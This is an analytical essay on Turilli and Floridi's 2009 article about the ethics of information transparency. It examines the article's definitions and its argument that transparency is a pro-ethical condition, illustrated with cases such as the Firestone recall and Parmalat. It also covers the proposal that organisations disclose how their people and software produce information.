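# Turilli and Floridi's "The ethics of information transparency" (2009)

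## What transparency meant before the article

Companies, governments and charities practise information transparency when they let outsiders see what they do and how they do it. In *The ethics of information transparency*, Turilli and Floridi (2009) argued that transparency is a "pro-ethical condition" rather than an ethical principle, because it can help or harm principles such as accountability and privacy depending on what an organisation discloses. They also argued that organisations should disclose how they produced their information, including the role of software.

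In 2009, Matteo Turilli worked at the Oxford University Computing Laboratory and the Oxford e-Research Centre. He had already published a method for building ethical requirements into software. Luciano Floridi was a philosopher at the University of Hertfordshire and a member of Oxford's Information Ethics Group. He had written widely on what information is, and had argued that a false statement, even a meaningful one, is not information in the full sense.

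### The Lisbon conference

Turilli presented an earlier version of the article in Lisbon, at a conference on information and communication technologies, transparency and social responsibility. The article's acknowledgements date the conference to 7–9 October 2007, but *Transparency in business and society* (Vaccaro and Madsen 2009), the introduction to the resulting journal issue, puts it in November. The conference was meant to bring together computer ethicists and business ethicists, who had been writing about transparency separately.

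Transparency was a timely subject when the article appeared. Vaccaro and Madsen point to Barack Obama's new memorandum on open government and to popular business books such as *The Naked Corporation*, and they quote the information ethicist Rafael Capurro's motto, "Be transparent! and then you are a good citizen". Their earlier paper, *Firm Information Transparency* (2006), gives a longer history. In the Middle Ages, villagers could walk into a craftsman's workshop and watch, but production later moved behind factory walls. From the early 1970s, consumers began to protest against business practices they thought unethical and to ask for more detail. The medieval part of this story is rather rosy, even with the aside that communities accused secretive craftsmen of wizardry, but it explains why people in 2007 talked about transparency as something companies owed the public and had stopped providing.

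Turilli and Floridi's article is the first of six papers in volume 11, number 2 of *Ethics and Information Technology*. In the same issue, Adele Santana and Donna Wood criticised Wikipedia, where anyone can follow the editing but the identities of contributors, editors and administrators often stay hidden. John Elia, in *Transparency rights, technology, and trust* (2009), argued that companies should decide what to disclose by asking what people have a right to know about threats to their basic interests. In their own paper, *Corporate dynamic transparency*, Vaccaro and Madsen called "corporate transparency" a volatile and imprecise term and objected to equating it with standardised reports.

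These authors mostly wanted better transparency, or more of it. Turilli and Floridi ask the more basic question of whether transparency is the sort of thing that can be ethically good at all. The editors seem to have partly missed this. They write in their introduction that Turilli and Floridi argue transparency is "not just an ethical principle in itself", but the article denies that it is one.

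### Two opposite meanings

The word "transparent" was a problem for a conference of this kind because its meaning differed between fields. In business ethics, information management and information ethics, a thing is transparent when outsiders can see it. Vaccaro and Madsen recount, for example, how consumer pressure forced Nike to reveal its factories' locations and its workers' pay and hours. In computing, a process is transparent when the user does not notice it. For example, a network is transparent when someone saving a document to a disk in another building sees only the usual "save" button.

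Turilli and Floridi call the two meanings irreconcilable and keep only the first, but both come from the image of a clear pane of glass, which shows what lies behind it because nobody notices the pane. Sturges (2007), in the *International Review of Information Ethics*, began with lines by George Herbert about a man who can rest his eye on a pane of glass or look through it, and described transparency as the absence of concealment. Business ethicists use the word to mean that people can see information, while software engineers usually mean that users don't notice the system.

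The confusion does damage when outsiders need to see the software itself. A bank's program might turn down a loan application in a second without showing any steps. An engineer could correctly call that program transparent, and the applicant could correctly call it opaque. Turilli and Floridi end by asking organisations to disclose what their software does, so a reader who applies the computing sense there will take the proposal to mean its opposite.

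### Three definitions

Turilli and Floridi start with three definitions of transparency from economics and business. They quote Winkler's European Central Bank working paper *Which kind of transparency* (2000), which defines it as the amount of information "upon which economic agents base their decisions or expectations". *Building Public Trust*, Samuel DiPiazza and Robert Eccles's 2002 book on corporate reporting, defines it as an "obligation to willingly provide to shareholders the information needed to make decisions". Vaccaro and Madsen's 2006 paper defines it as the "degree of completeness of information, provided by each company to the market" about its business activities.

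Turilli and Floridi say that Winkler's definition concerns the people who use the information, while the other two concern the provider's act of disclosing it. This is right about Vaccaro and Madsen's definition, since a company could achieve completeness by publishing everything, even if nobody read it. DiPiazza and Eccles's is harder to classify. The company has the duty, but what it must disclose depends on what shareholders need to make decisions, so nobody can judge whether it has done enough without considering the shareholders too. Theirs is also the only definition in moral language. It describes an obligation, which a company can fail to meet, whereas a company can have more or less of something without deserving praise or blame. Turilli and Floridi do not comment on this difference, although it bears directly on their claim that transparency is not an ethical principle.

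The definitions differ slightly in their original sources. Holmes (2002), reviewing DiPiazza and Eccles's book, quotes them as saying that corporations owe information to shareholders "and other stakeholders". The article's version leaves out those last three words, which extend the duty to employees, customers and neighbours as well as investors.

Winkler's case is odder. The European Central Bank was new, and critics were accusing it of secrecy. The economist Volker Hahn cites a *Financial Times* commentary of October 1998 which complained that the bank meant to decide in secret, using forecasts it would not publish. Winkler's reply, as the paper's abstract gives it, was that most academics defined transparency too simply. When communication is imperfect, more openness does not always bring more clarity. A trader who reads a bank's conditional forecast as a promise has more information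 than before and a worse idea of what the bank will do. Transparency therefore depends mainly on what Winkler calls "common understanding", a way of interpreting the bank's statements that the bank and its audience share. This is hard to square with a definition by amount. The words that Turilli and Floridi quote, with two gaps in them, read more like the view Winkler wanted to replace. (A bank under fire for publishing too little had an obvious interest in the argument that quantity is not the point. The argument may be correct all the same.)

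Vaccaro and Madsen define transparency by completeness, but only as a way to measure it. They describe five pressures on a firm and conclude that complete transparency is not a reasonable choice for a company. If a firm faced pressure only from customers, it would disclose as much as it could, because people would rather buy from a company whose workings they can see. If it faced pressure only from competitors, it would disclose nothing, since rivals would exploit whatever it revealed. Investors alone would get as much information as they needed to check on their money. The other two pressures are privacy and security. Employees do not want their salaries and medical conditions made public, and a nuclear power station that published detailed plans would help anyone who wanted to attack it.

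### Disclosed but out of reach

All three definitions conflate disclosure and accessibility, which do not always occur together. Disclosure is the provider's intentional act of revealing information, while information is accessible if someone else can obtain it.

Vaccaro and Madsen's case study is Artsana, an Italian maker of products for children and hospitals. Before the 1990s it published only what the law required, which meant product instructions and a balance sheet. By 2006 it had 26 websites with more than 10,000 pages, which Vaccaro and Madsen count as a major increase in transparency. It was certainly a major increase in disclosure. But suppose a parent wants to know which factory made a particular pushchair, and the answer is on one of those pages, in a language the parent cannot read, with no menu or search box leading to it. The company has disclosed the information, but the parent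 still does not have it. A measure of completeness would not reveal this problem, although nothing in the case study suggests that Artsana hid things this way.

Turilli and Floridi recognise that access and disclosure both matter. They describe transparency as the possibility of accessing what someone has "intentionally revealed through a process of disclosure", which links the two ideas without formally defining either. For the recipient, they add, transparency depends on whether and on what conditions the information is available, and on how far it helps in making a decision. But they hold that providers shape all of this by choosing what to reveal and in what form, so they use "transparency" to mean the provider's choice of which information to make accessible to others.

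Turilli and Floridi's account implies, though they do not say so, that a leak is not transparency, even if the public learns exactly what it would have learned from an honest report, because the organisation did not choose to reveal anything. It is less clear whether disclosure required by law counts. Vaccaro and Madsen call a company opaque if it discloses only what the law requires, but Turilli and Floridi treat the law as one of the constraints on a provider's choice, which suggests that a compulsory filing can still count.

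By taking the provider's perspective, Turilli and Floridi also set aside the question of what the audience makes of the information, which most interested Winkler. They openly defer the ethics of how individuals use disclosed information in their decisions to a separate article. This is a reasonable way to limit the scope of an eight-page paper, but it leaves out much of what can go wrong with transparency.

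### Respect and trust

Moral philosophers had been arguing about transparency before 2009, and two of them had reached nearly opposite conclusions. Turilli and Floridi cite neither.

The media ethicist Patrick Lee Plaisance argued in 2007 that transparency is part of what it means to act ethically. He based this on Immanuel Kant's view that human beings have dignity because they can reason and choose for themselves. Lying interferes with that capacity because the deceived person serves a plan without the chance to accept or refuse it. Respect for persons therefore rules out lying, and on Plaisance's view it also supports a wider commitment to openness and honesty. He thought his colleagues had missed this because they were too simplistic in applying Kant's categorical imperative, the test of whether one could want everyone to act on one's own rule.

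If Plaisance is right, transparency looks much more like a principle than Turilli and Floridi allow. The difficult step is from honesty to disclosure. A company that publishes nothing about its factories has not lied to anyone, so a Kantian who finds fault with it has to add that withholding what people need for a decision also fails to respect them as choosers. That is plausible for the side effects of a medicine but much less so for a recipe, and the rule against lying does not settle which information must be disclosed. Not all readers of Kant agree with Plaisance. Bowen (2025), in *Why risky and amoral ‘transparency’ fails as a lone ethical concept*, draws partly on Kant to argue that transparency alone gives poor ethical guidance.

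Onora O'Neill, also a philosopher, argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that the general reverence for accountability and transparency, with the inspectors and auditors it brought, had fostered a climate of suspicion in Britain, as Times Higher Education's *In the news* reported at the time. She also argued that people who know that everything they write will become public "may massage the truth", in a passage that Nguyen quotes in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022). The public then has more documents but less reason to believe them. Head teachers and employers, for instance, may write references so bland that they tell the reader nothing.

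O'Neill's mechanism is easy to recognise, but that does not show how often it operates or whether it outweighs the frauds that openness exposes. In a later chapter, *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication* (2006), she noted that many British institutions seemed less trusted after fifteen years of transparency requirements than before, and asked whether the supposed evidence of decline might be misleading. She granted that transparency is an effective antidote to secrecy, but objected that it is a one-sided standard that asks too little of anyone who wants to communicate. An institution can meet it by publishing material without caring whether anyone understands it.

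That is close to Winkler's point about central banks. Nguyen later extended O'Neill's argument by claiming that even experts who refuse to deceive may start to act only on reasons that outsiders can follow, and so lose the use of their expertise. Charities did something like this when the watchdog Charity Navigator ranked them largely by how small a share of their spending went to overhead. Many cut overhead they needed, because donors could understand the ratio but could not easily judge the charities' work.

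Turilli and Floridi are closer to O'Neill than to Plaisance because they think disclosure can do moral harm as well as good. They were thinking more of businesses than of head teachers. So-called ethical banks win customers by publishing the principles behind their investments, while Shell faced international protests over the Brent Spar, an oil storage buoy it planned to sink at sea. A company that discloses information about itself lets people check its conduct against its professed values, and they may find that it falls short.

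Against this background, Turilli and Floridi asked three questions: what the ethical nature of information transparency is, what information affects that nature, and what "heterogeneous" organisations should disclose. In these organisations, people and partly autonomous hardware and software do the work together.

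## The argument that transparency is not an ethical principle

Turilli and Floridi begin with disclosures that have no moral importance. An operating system shows its user that new e-mail has arrived, for example, or that an upgrade is ready to install. The designers chose to reveal this information, so it counts as transparency under the article's definition, but nobody would praise or blame them for it. The argument built on such examples takes up only a few paragraphs. Written out in full, with one step that Turilli and Floridi leave unstated, it runs:

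1. An organisation practises transparency when it chooses to make information accessible to others.
2. Some of these disclosures have no ethical effect.
3. An ethical principle cannot be neutral in some of its instances. (This is the unstated step.)
4. Transparency is therefore not an ethical principle in itself.
5. A disclosure does have an ethical effect when the information bears on ethical principles, and the effect can be good or bad.
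6. Transparency is therefore a pro-ethical condition, which can enable or impair ethical principles.

The label "pro-ethical" is slightly misleading, because "pro" suggests that transparency always supports ethics. Turilli and Floridi mention in their abstract that transparency can enable or impair ethical practices and principles, but they mention only enabling in their conclusion.

Turilli and Floridi offer two more examples of neutral disclosure, both weaker than the e-mail notice. Lamming and colleagues (2004) studied companies that share sensitive information with their suppliers, and judged the sharing by its commercial importance. Winkler judged a central bank's openness by its effect on monetary policy. The disclosures may still have had ethical effects that these researchers did not assess. In *Monetary policy communication in turbulent times*, a 2014 speech he gave as president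 of the European Central Bank, Draghi called a transparent central bank "not only more accountable, but also more effective". Accountability is one of the ethical principles on Turilli and Floridi's own list, so a central bank's disclosures look neutral only to someone who considers just their efficiency.

That leaves the e-mail notice. One neutral example is enough, provided that an ethical principle can never be neutral.

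### The unspoken premise

Is that true of ethical principles? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* distinguishes two kinds of moral principle. Under an absolute principle, every action of a certain kind is right, or every one is wrong, whatever else is true of it. Under a contributory principle, a certain feature always counts for an action, or always counts against it, though other features may outweigh it. For instance, if breaking a promise always counts against an action, it still counts against missing a promised lunch to drive an injured stranger to hospital, even though missing the lunch is right overall.

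On either view, the e-mail notice is a problem for anyone who thinks disclosure is always good. A contributory principle fails if the feature it names sometimes makes no moral difference or counts in the opposite direction. Disclosure makes no moral difference in the e-mail notice, and it seems to make an act worse when someone publishes a stranger's medical history. So the premise is respectable, and Turilli and Floridi could have defended it.

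But many philosophers would reject it. Particularists hold that any consideration can change its force from case to case. An act's illegality is usually a reason against it, but it can be a reason for it if the law is unjust and the point is to protest. If all moral considerations behave like this, transparency is no different from honesty or kindness. Some defenders of moral principles do not need invariance either. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge favour what they call "default principles", which are hedged, according to a review of their book *Principled Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The e-mail notice is no objection to a hedged principle of transparency, which might require organisations to disclose what people need to know to protect themselves unless there is a good reason for secrecy.

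The premise also counts against principles that Turilli and Floridi accept. They consider anonymity an ethical principle, but anonymity in an office survey about biscuits protects nobody. They could reply that the survey is only one instance of a practice, while the principle concerns when people are entitled to anonymity. This is a good reply, but a defender of transparency can use it too. Disclosure can be trivial in a particular case even if organisations sometimes owe it to people. The neutrality argument shows that disclosing information is not good in itself, but it does not rule out a duty to disclose some things.

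### Dependence and regulation

The more useful part of the article is its account of how information bears on ethical principles. Turilli and Floridi describe two relations, dependence and regulation.

An ethical principle depends on information when people cannot uphold it without that information. The article's four examples are accountability, safety, welfare and informed consent. Shareholders cannot hold directors to account for losses they do not know about, and a patient cannot give informed consent to an operation without knowing the risks. Turilli and Floridi quote Christine Mallin, a scholar of corporate governance, who wrote that without transparency "accountability would not exist in any meaningful way".

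In regulation, a principle limits how people may access, use, spread or store information. The four examples are privacy, anonymity, freedom of expression and copyright. Copyright is a legal right, but Turilli and Floridi explain in a footnote that they mean the ethical principles that inspired lawmakers to create it. Freedom of expression is an odd example because it usually protects the spread of information more than it restricts it. It appears in a diagram without discussion.

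Transparency helps the principles in the dependence group. Turilli and Floridi argue that it can help those in the regulation group too, although it can also threaten them. An organisation can serve privacy by publishing the limits it places on information. For example, a clinic keeps a patient's test results confidential but uses a consent form to tell the patient who may see them and for what purpose. The patient can then decide whether to take the test, and can complain if the clinic breaks its word. Similarly, a publisher can support copyright by telling readers how much of a book they may copy.

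This is right but incomplete, because publishing a limit doesn't make it a good one. A clinic could truthfully announce that it sells test results to advertisers. Its patients would know how their results were used, but they would have almost no privacy. The announcement gives them a chance to go elsewhere, which helps little if there is no other clinic.

### Two recalls

For safety and welfare, Turilli and Floridi cite Ford's 2001 recall of 13 million Firestone tyres and a recall of 10 million laptops whose batteries could catch fire. Drivers who do not know that their tyres may come apart have no reason to replace them.

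Both cases are more complicated than the article's single sentence about them suggests. Firestone had already announced a recall of about 14.4 million tyres in August 2000, according to the US road safety regulator NHTSA's *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001). In May 2001 Ford said it would replace up to 13 million more (CNN Money, 2001). Ford offered the new tyres free without formally declaring the old ones defective, while Firestone insisted that its tyres were safe. NHTSA thought this was not enough, because owners are more likely to act when they learn of a safety defect than when a manufacturer offers a replacement. By September 2001 it had complaints on file that linked tread separation in these tyres and the ones recalled earlier to 192 deaths. Ford had also replaced Firestone tyres on vehicles in the Middle East, Southeast Asia and South America,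 but did not tell NHTSA until the summer of 2000, after NHTSA had opened its own investigation.

The laptop recall in 2006 was actually a recall of batteries made by Sony, which put the worldwide total at nearly 10 million, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Govt Issues Recall for Sony Batteries* (2006). In its notice for 340,000 of them, *Sony Recalls Notebook Computer Batteries Due to Previous Fires* (2006), the US consumer safety agency (CPSC) warned of a fire hazard, listed the affected models and told owners to remove the batteries until they heard from the computer's manufacturer. Meanwhile a Sony spokesman said, "This is not a safety issue", as quoted in domain-b's *Sony apologises to consumers for its battery problems* (2006). Someone who heard only the spokesman would have known about the recall but had little reason to hurry.

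The recalls support the claim that safety depends on disclosure. They also suggest that announcing a recall is not enough. People need to be told plainly what the danger is and what to do about it.

### How disclosure does harm

Turilli and Floridi argue that an organisation can impair ethical principles by disclosing false details, too little information or too much. Their best-known examples are corporate frauds, including Enron and Parmalat. Enron, an American energy company, used partnerships to keep debts off its balance sheet, and described the partnerships so obscurely that few investors understood them. Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, reported billions of euros in a bank account that did not exist. Investors who trusted the published accounts had no way to hold the managers responsible before the companies collapsed, and they lost their money in the collapse.

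These cases support the argument less well than they seem to. If false statements are not information, as Floridi holds, Parmalat disclosed no information about its imaginary bank account, and the fraud was not a case of information transparency. Anyone who thinks transparency is an ethical principle would say that Parmalat violated it. The fraud shows that lying harms accountability, which is not in dispute.

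Partial disclosure is a better example, because every statement in it can be true. A company might tell its customers that it encrypts their personal data but not that it shares the data with a hundred partners. The customers would feel safer than they are, which is the "sense of false security" that Turilli and Floridi warn about. A selective summary can have the same effect. According to NHTSA's report, Ford and Firestone began a survey of tyres from the south-western United States in September 1999. Ford collected 243 tyres, but the companies had only seven cut apart, and six of those had internal separations. Firestone nevertheless told Ford in April 2000 that the tyres "revealed no deficiencies". Ford was about to close its own investigation when NHTSA stepped in.

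Turilli and Floridi give no example of excessive disclosure as such, although it is the strongest evidence for their view. If the nuclear power station in Vaccaro and Madsen's example published its plans, the transparency itself would cause harm, even if the station had neither lied nor left anything out. Too much disclosure can also bury the information that matters, which was Winkler's worry about central banks. A patient given a forty-page consent form may learn less from it than from a single page.

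### Opening medical records to researchers

One of the article's examples involves both relations. Turilli and Floridi note that giving researchers access to electronic medical records may help them save lives but may also expose patients to fraud or a breach of privacy. They do not work through the example, but their framework makes that fairly easy.

Suppose a hospital wants to let researchers study whether a common drug damages the kidneys. Safety and welfare depend on the hospital's records, since nobody can detect the damage without knowing who took the drug and what happened to them. Privacy and anonymity regulate the same records. The hospital might remove names, admit only approved researchers, allow them to study only this drug, forbid them to pass the records on, and make them delete their copies afterwards.

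The hospital then has a further disclosure to make, to a different audience. It should tell patients who will see their records and under what limits. This serves privacy, because patients can object and can check whether the hospital keeps its promises. It also serves informed consent, which depends on the same facts. So the hospital discloses records to the researchers and rules to the patients, and it can get either disclosure wrong:

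- It could tell patients that the records are anonymous when they still contain dates of birth and postcodes, which may be enough to identify someone.
- It could mention the researchers to patients but leave out an insurance company that will also have access.
- It could send the researchers names and addresses that they do not need.
- It could strip out so much that the researchers can no longer connect the drug with the damage.

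A careful hospital can avoid most of these mistakes, which removes much of the apparent conflict between research and privacy, but not all of it. If only one person in a town has a rare disease, the details that make the record useful to researchers also reveal whose record it is. Publishing the rules does not change that, and without those details the record would no longer be useful to researchers.

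### Judging case by case

Turilli and Floridi reject both full disclosure and complete secrecy because neither guarantees good results and both risk bad ones. They conclude that organisations should weigh the ethical consequences of disclosure "on a case-by-case basis". Their objection to the extremes is weaker than it sounds, because case-by-case judgement does not guarantee good results either. The hospital example is a better argument, because full disclosure would reveal patients' names to strangers and complete secrecy would stop the research.

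When organisations judge case by case what to disclose, they often have something to lose. Firestone had ample opportunity to consider its tyres carefully, and it concluded that they were fine. NHTSA justified stating its own findings partly by saying that it had no financial stake in the dispute. A rule requiring manufacturers to report every foreign replacement programme would produce some pointless paperwork, but it would make it harder for them to convince themselves that they should stay silent. Turilli and Floridi write as if the only alternatives to case-by-case judgement were full disclosure and complete secrecy, so they do not consider such rules.

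Turilli and Floridi also give no rule for weighing principles that conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contributory principles in general provide no method for adding up the considerations. Some philosophers try to rank the principles, while others leave the matter to judgement. Still, a hospital manager who reads the article will learn which questions to ask about the patient with the rare disease, but not how to answer them.

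*Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) defines transparency as the right people being able to get and understand enough relevant information for what they need to do. This helps the hospital decide how much to disclose in the easier cases. Researchers studying kidney damage need doses and test results but not names, while patients need to know the limits on access but not the researchers' statistical methods. The definition rules out disclosures that serve no purpose, but it does not settle what to do about the patient with the rare disease, whose identifying details are the ones the researchers need.

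## The proposal to disclose how information was produced

Turilli and Floridi argue that when an organisation publishes a result, readers also need to know how the organisation arrived at it. For example, if a firm received 10,000 complaints last year and its annual report correctly states that it closed 98% of them within 30 days, readers would also need to know how the firm produced that figure.

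### From data to information

In Floridi's philosophy, a datum is a difference, or a "lack of uniformity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* gives the example of a black dot, which is a datum only because the paper around it is white. A hard disk produces data when its head magnetises part of a plate. Data are semantic information only when they are well formed (arranged by the rules of a code or language), meaningful and true.

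Turilli and Floridi list four operations that turn data into information: interpretation, correlation, deduction and inference. They do not define them, but the example of the invented firm gives a rough idea of each. The firm's database holds rows of dates and one-letter codes. An analyst interprets the code C as "closed", correlates each closing date with the date the complaint arrived, and deduces from the counts that the firm closed 9,800 of 10,000 complaints in time. The managers then infer that the firm deals with complaints promptly.

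Only the arithmetic is beyond dispute. At this firm, the code C can mean either that the customer received an answer or merely that nobody is working on the case any more. Software closed 3,000 of the 9,800 complaints automatically, without an answer. The figure of 98% is still true, even though the firm answered only 6,800 complaints in time, or 68%.

Turilli and Floridi write that the processes behind information are "not ethically neutral". People can collect, match and interpret data accurately or carelessly, fairly or unfairly. This also applies to work that produces only more data, such as merging two databases.

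As a universal claim this is too strong. Someone who averages a month's rainfall makes no moral choice worth mentioning. Turilli and Floridi think that a disclosure can be neutral, so they have no obvious reason to deny that a calculation can be too. They conclude, more mildly, that "in many circumstances there may be a real need" to disclose the ethical details of a process.

### What accountability needs

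Turilli and Floridi argue that accountability requires more than raw data or a finished figure. People also need to know whether whoever produced the figure was accurate and fair, and whether the figure is true of the actions it is supposed to describe. The article's examples are financial statements that do not explain how the company collected and interpreted its numbers, and statistics published without their method.

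Suppose the invented firm's shareholders want to judge its head of complaints. If they see only the 98% figure, they might give her a bonus. If the firm also explains its process, including the 3,000 cases that software closed without an answer, they can calculate the 68% themselves. But they still cannot tell whether she did anything wrong. The software may only remove duplicates, such as when a customer sends the same complaint four times, and 68% would then understate her work.

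To settle that, they need to know the software's rule, which is to close any unanswered complaint on day 29. (The 200 late complaints came by post, which the software does not handle.) So the software closed those 3,000 complaints because they were about to miss the deadline, and the firm would have come close to its target even if its staff had answered no complaints.

Turilli and Floridi exaggerate slightly when they say that without details of this kind it is "all but impossible" to know whether a figure comes from an ethical practice. A journalist could call a few hundred of the customers and find that roughly three in ten had heard nothing. But outsiders rarely have the customers' phone numbers, and they would not learn the rule from the calls.

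### The anonymising internet service

Turilli and Floridi extend the argument to principles that regulate information, such as anonymity. Their example is a company that offers an anonymising proxy. It passes its customers' web browsing, e-mail and chat through its own servers, so websites receive the company's address instead of the customer's.

The customer pays for a promise that nobody can connect them with what they do online. But the company itself could easily make that connection, and customers can't tell from the service whether it keeps records. So Turilli and Floridi conclude that the company must disclose how it handles personal and usage data.

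Turilli and Floridi are vague about what the disclosure should contain. They want the company to say whether it followed principles such as fairness or accuracy, but a customer would learn more from a list of the records the servers keep, how long they keep them and who can read them. The main worry is that someone could correlate these records. One file might hold the times when customers connected, and another the times when the servers fetched particular pages. Neither file links a name to a website, but someone who matched the two might work out who had read what. A company could have both files and still truthfully say that it stores no browsing histories.

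### People and software together

An organisation can often explain its process by describing what its staff do. Office policies and accounting rules already help outsiders reconstruct how employees behaved. But banks, power plants and public administrations are heterogeneous organisations, in which software does part of the work. Turilli and Floridi call any such man-made hardware or software a "computational artefact". Some artefacts, like word processors, extend what a person can do, while others, like automated trading systems, act in a person's place.

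Turilli and Floridi say that if the organisation describes only the staff, it achieves "only partial transparency". That seems too mild for the complaints firm. Its staff manual says that a clerk reads each complaint, writes a reply and closes the case. This accurately describes the clerks' work, but anyone who read it next to the 98% would wrongly conclude that 9,800 customers had received replies, and would be more confident of this than someone who had seen only the figure.

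Turilli had already described the underlying difficulty in *Ethical protocols design* (2007). He called it the Ethical Consistency Problem, the problem of how an organisation can bind its people and its machines by the same principles so that its conduct as a whole is consistent. His example was identity theft. Regulations restrict the employees who handle sensitive data, but the programs that copy and exchange it operate under few constraints, if any.

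### Turning principles into preconditions

Before an organisation can disclose which principles its software respects, someone has to connect those principles to the software's operations. Turilli and Floridi think this is hard because programmers specify operations in formal languages, which are far removed from the ordinary language in which people state principles. They recommend the method from Turilli's 2007 paper.

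Turilli and Floridi say the method begins with descriptive research into which ethical requirements matter where the software will run. The 2007 paper skips this step and takes the principles as given. Turilli did the fieldwork separately, in two exploratory case studies of how software developers and medical researchers deal with ethics in their work. He presented them in *Ethics and the practice of software design* (2009), a talk given at Oxford eleven days before the article went online.

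In the next step, translation, Turilli divides a principle into the people and things it concerns, the operations it governs and the constraint it places on them. He then restates the constraint using what he calls control closure. The control closure of an operation is everyone and everything whose state the operation depends on. Formally, it is the set of processes "whose state variables are needed to perform the operation", where a process can be a person or a piece of software and a state variable is a fact about it, such as whether a customer has consented.

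Turilli illustrates this with a camera phone. The principle is that nobody may use a person's data to extract information without that person's consent, so the person in the picture must belong to the control closure of taking it. He compares three designs:

1. The user presses a button and the phone saves the picture. The control closure is {phone, user}, so the design fails.
2. The phone also makes a noise, as phones sold in Korea and Japan had to. The control closure is still {phone, user}. The person in the picture may hear the noise and object, but the phone takes the picture anyway.
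3. The phone first contacts a device carried by the person in the picture, and saves the picture only if that device is set to "allow". The control closure is {phone, user, subject}, and the design passes.

In the third design, the phone cannot take the picture without consent. Turilli notes that this binds the phone much more strictly than principles bind people, who can break a rule and face the consequences.

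The complaints firm could use the same method. Its principle might be that anyone who complains is entitled to an answer, and the operation to constrain is closing a complaint. Under the day-29 rule, the control closure of an automatic closure contains only the software, which consults its own clock and records. The firm needs to bring in the clerk who writes the answer, with a precondition like this:

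> The software may close a complaint only if answer_sent = 1 for that complaint.

Here the variable answer_sent changes from 0 to 1 when a clerk sends a reply. This precondition would have blocked all 3,000 automatic closures. The firm would have had to report 68% or find people to write 3,000 more replies. If it published the precondition, readers would also know what "closed" meant.

Control closure alone does not protect the subject's privacy, because it identifies whose state matters but not what that state must be. A phone that photographed only people whose devices were set to "forbid" would have the same control closure as the third design, {phone, user, subject}, because the picture would still depend on the subject's device. *Dynamics of Control* (Sanders and Turilli, 2007), which the 2009 article cites for the formal version, presents a measure of how widely an action is distributed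 "without regard to its functionality". The protection comes from the required value, "allow" or answer_sent = 1. Turilli includes such values in his examples, but his formal privacy requirements specify only that the person must belong to the control closure.

The variable can also stop matching the principle. Suppose a programmer lets the software set answer_sent to 1 when it e-mails "Thank you for your message". The precondition would then hold and the automatic closures would resume, although no customer had received a real answer. A firm with a reason to do so can stretch even a seemingly simple concept like "answer". *Designing Data Protection Safeguards Ethically*, a paper on building privacy rules into technology, describes a similar problem with legal concepts. Designing a hospital system that stores patients' names apart from their treatments is fairly simple, but it is much harder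 to formalise who counts as the "controller" of some data, which European authorities said may take a lengthy investigation to determine.

### Falsehoods and misleading truths

Turilli and Floridi write that disclosed information is "supposed" to be true, so Parmalat's false accounts fit badly among their examples of harmful transparency.

Floridi had argued for this requirement in an earlier paper, *In Defence of the Veridical Nature of Semantic Information* (2007). If false statements counted as information, he argued, people could keep adding information to a database by adding statements at random, even if every second one contradicted an earlier one. A copyist who replaced a true sentence with a false one in the last manuscript of an ancient work might also have lost no information.

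Lundgren, who thinks information can be true or false, replies with the example of a jury that hears two contradictory witnesses. Most people would say that the jury has information from both and must decide which information is false. On Floridi's view, the jury must decide which testimony is information, which is an odd way to describe its job. Lundgren would keep "veridical semantic information" as a narrower category. De Medeiros (2026) continues the dispute in *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited*, arguing that Floridi's distinction between being information and being informative is unstable.

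Turilli and Floridi could adopt Lundgren's broader sense of "information", or say that transparency means disclosing content that the organisation presents as true. Neither change would weaken their case for disclosing how information was produced. In *A Floridian dilemma*, Søe considers the whole disagreement verbal, since both sides accept that some meaningful content is true and some is not, and differ only over which of it to call "information".

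Søe also raises the more serious problem that true information can mislead. Police officers ask a man whether he knows where the bank robber is. The man is the robber, and he replies, "He is not far away". His statement is true, so it counts as information on Floridi's definition, but it misleads the officers. The firm's 98% figure is also true but misleading, and an honest account of how the firm arrived at it would correct the false impression.

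### Who checks the account?

An account of a process is itself information that somebody produced. If shareholders cannot rely on the 98% until they know how the firm arrived at it, they have the same reason to doubt the firm's explanation. Each further explanation would raise the same doubt, so someone outside the firm eventually has to check. Turilli and Floridi mention that the law may require accounting or regulatory methods, but they do not discuss who should do the checking. This matters because outside checks can fail. In their own example, Enron had an outside auditor, Andersen, whose results they call "uninformative" because they were not true.

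Some accounts are much easier to check than others. In an afternoon, an inspector with access to the complaints firm's records could count the cases that closed without a reply. The anonymising service would have to prove that certain records do not exist, and an inspector who found none one day could not rule out their existence the next.

A company may also publish one software design and run another. Turilli says his tool can be used to analyse existing systems as well as design new ones, so an inspector could compare the running program with the published design. But the inspector would need access to the running program, which the published design does not provide.

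### Systems that learn

Programmers write preconditions when they design a system, but some systems learn their behaviour from data afterwards. Turilli allows for this in his 2007 paper, where he reserves the word "agent" for something that can change the rules it follows, such as a thermostat that learns its tenants' preferences and how to tell warm seasons from cold ones.

A precondition can still limit such a system. Whatever the thermostat learns, its designers can stop it from turning on the heating when the room is already at 25 degrees. Likewise, if the complaints firm replaced its day-29 rule with a program that learned from past cases which complaints to close, the precondition answer_sent = 1 would still stop it from closing unanswered ones. This would work even if nobody understood how the program made its choices, which is useful because learned behaviour can be hard to explain.

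But the precondition doesn't restrict how the program chooses among permitted actions. The program might learn to put complaints from poorer districts at the back of the queue. Every closure could still satisfy the precondition, because the unfairness appears only in the pattern across thousands of cases. The firm could test for that pattern by comparing waiting times, but someone would first have to think of doing so, and the results would come from watching the system run rather than from its design.

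The problem is worse if the firm also uses a learned program to decide whether a letter counts as an answer. The precondition would then depend on the sort of behaviour it was meant to constrain, and a reader who saw the rule would not know what it required. One of Turilli's own privacy requirements has a similar weakness, because it protects only "relevant" information and someone or something has to decide what is relevant. He ends the paper by asking which principles an organisation can build into its machines and which it must leave to people's good will. Consent is a good candidate for building in, since a person can give or refuse it before each operation, but fairness across a whole population is much less suitable.

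## Use and criticism in the ethics of algorithms and AI, 2016 to 2026

Turilli and Floridi took most of their examples from business, but Floridi and others later brought the article into the debate about algorithms that help decide who gets a loan, a job or parole.

### A borrowed definition

In 2016, Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues, Floridi among them, surveyed the ethical problems that algorithms raise. Their general definition of transparency, taken from the 2009 article, covers the availability of information, the conditions for accessing it, and how it may support the user's decisions. They also cited the article for the requirement that information be comprehensible.

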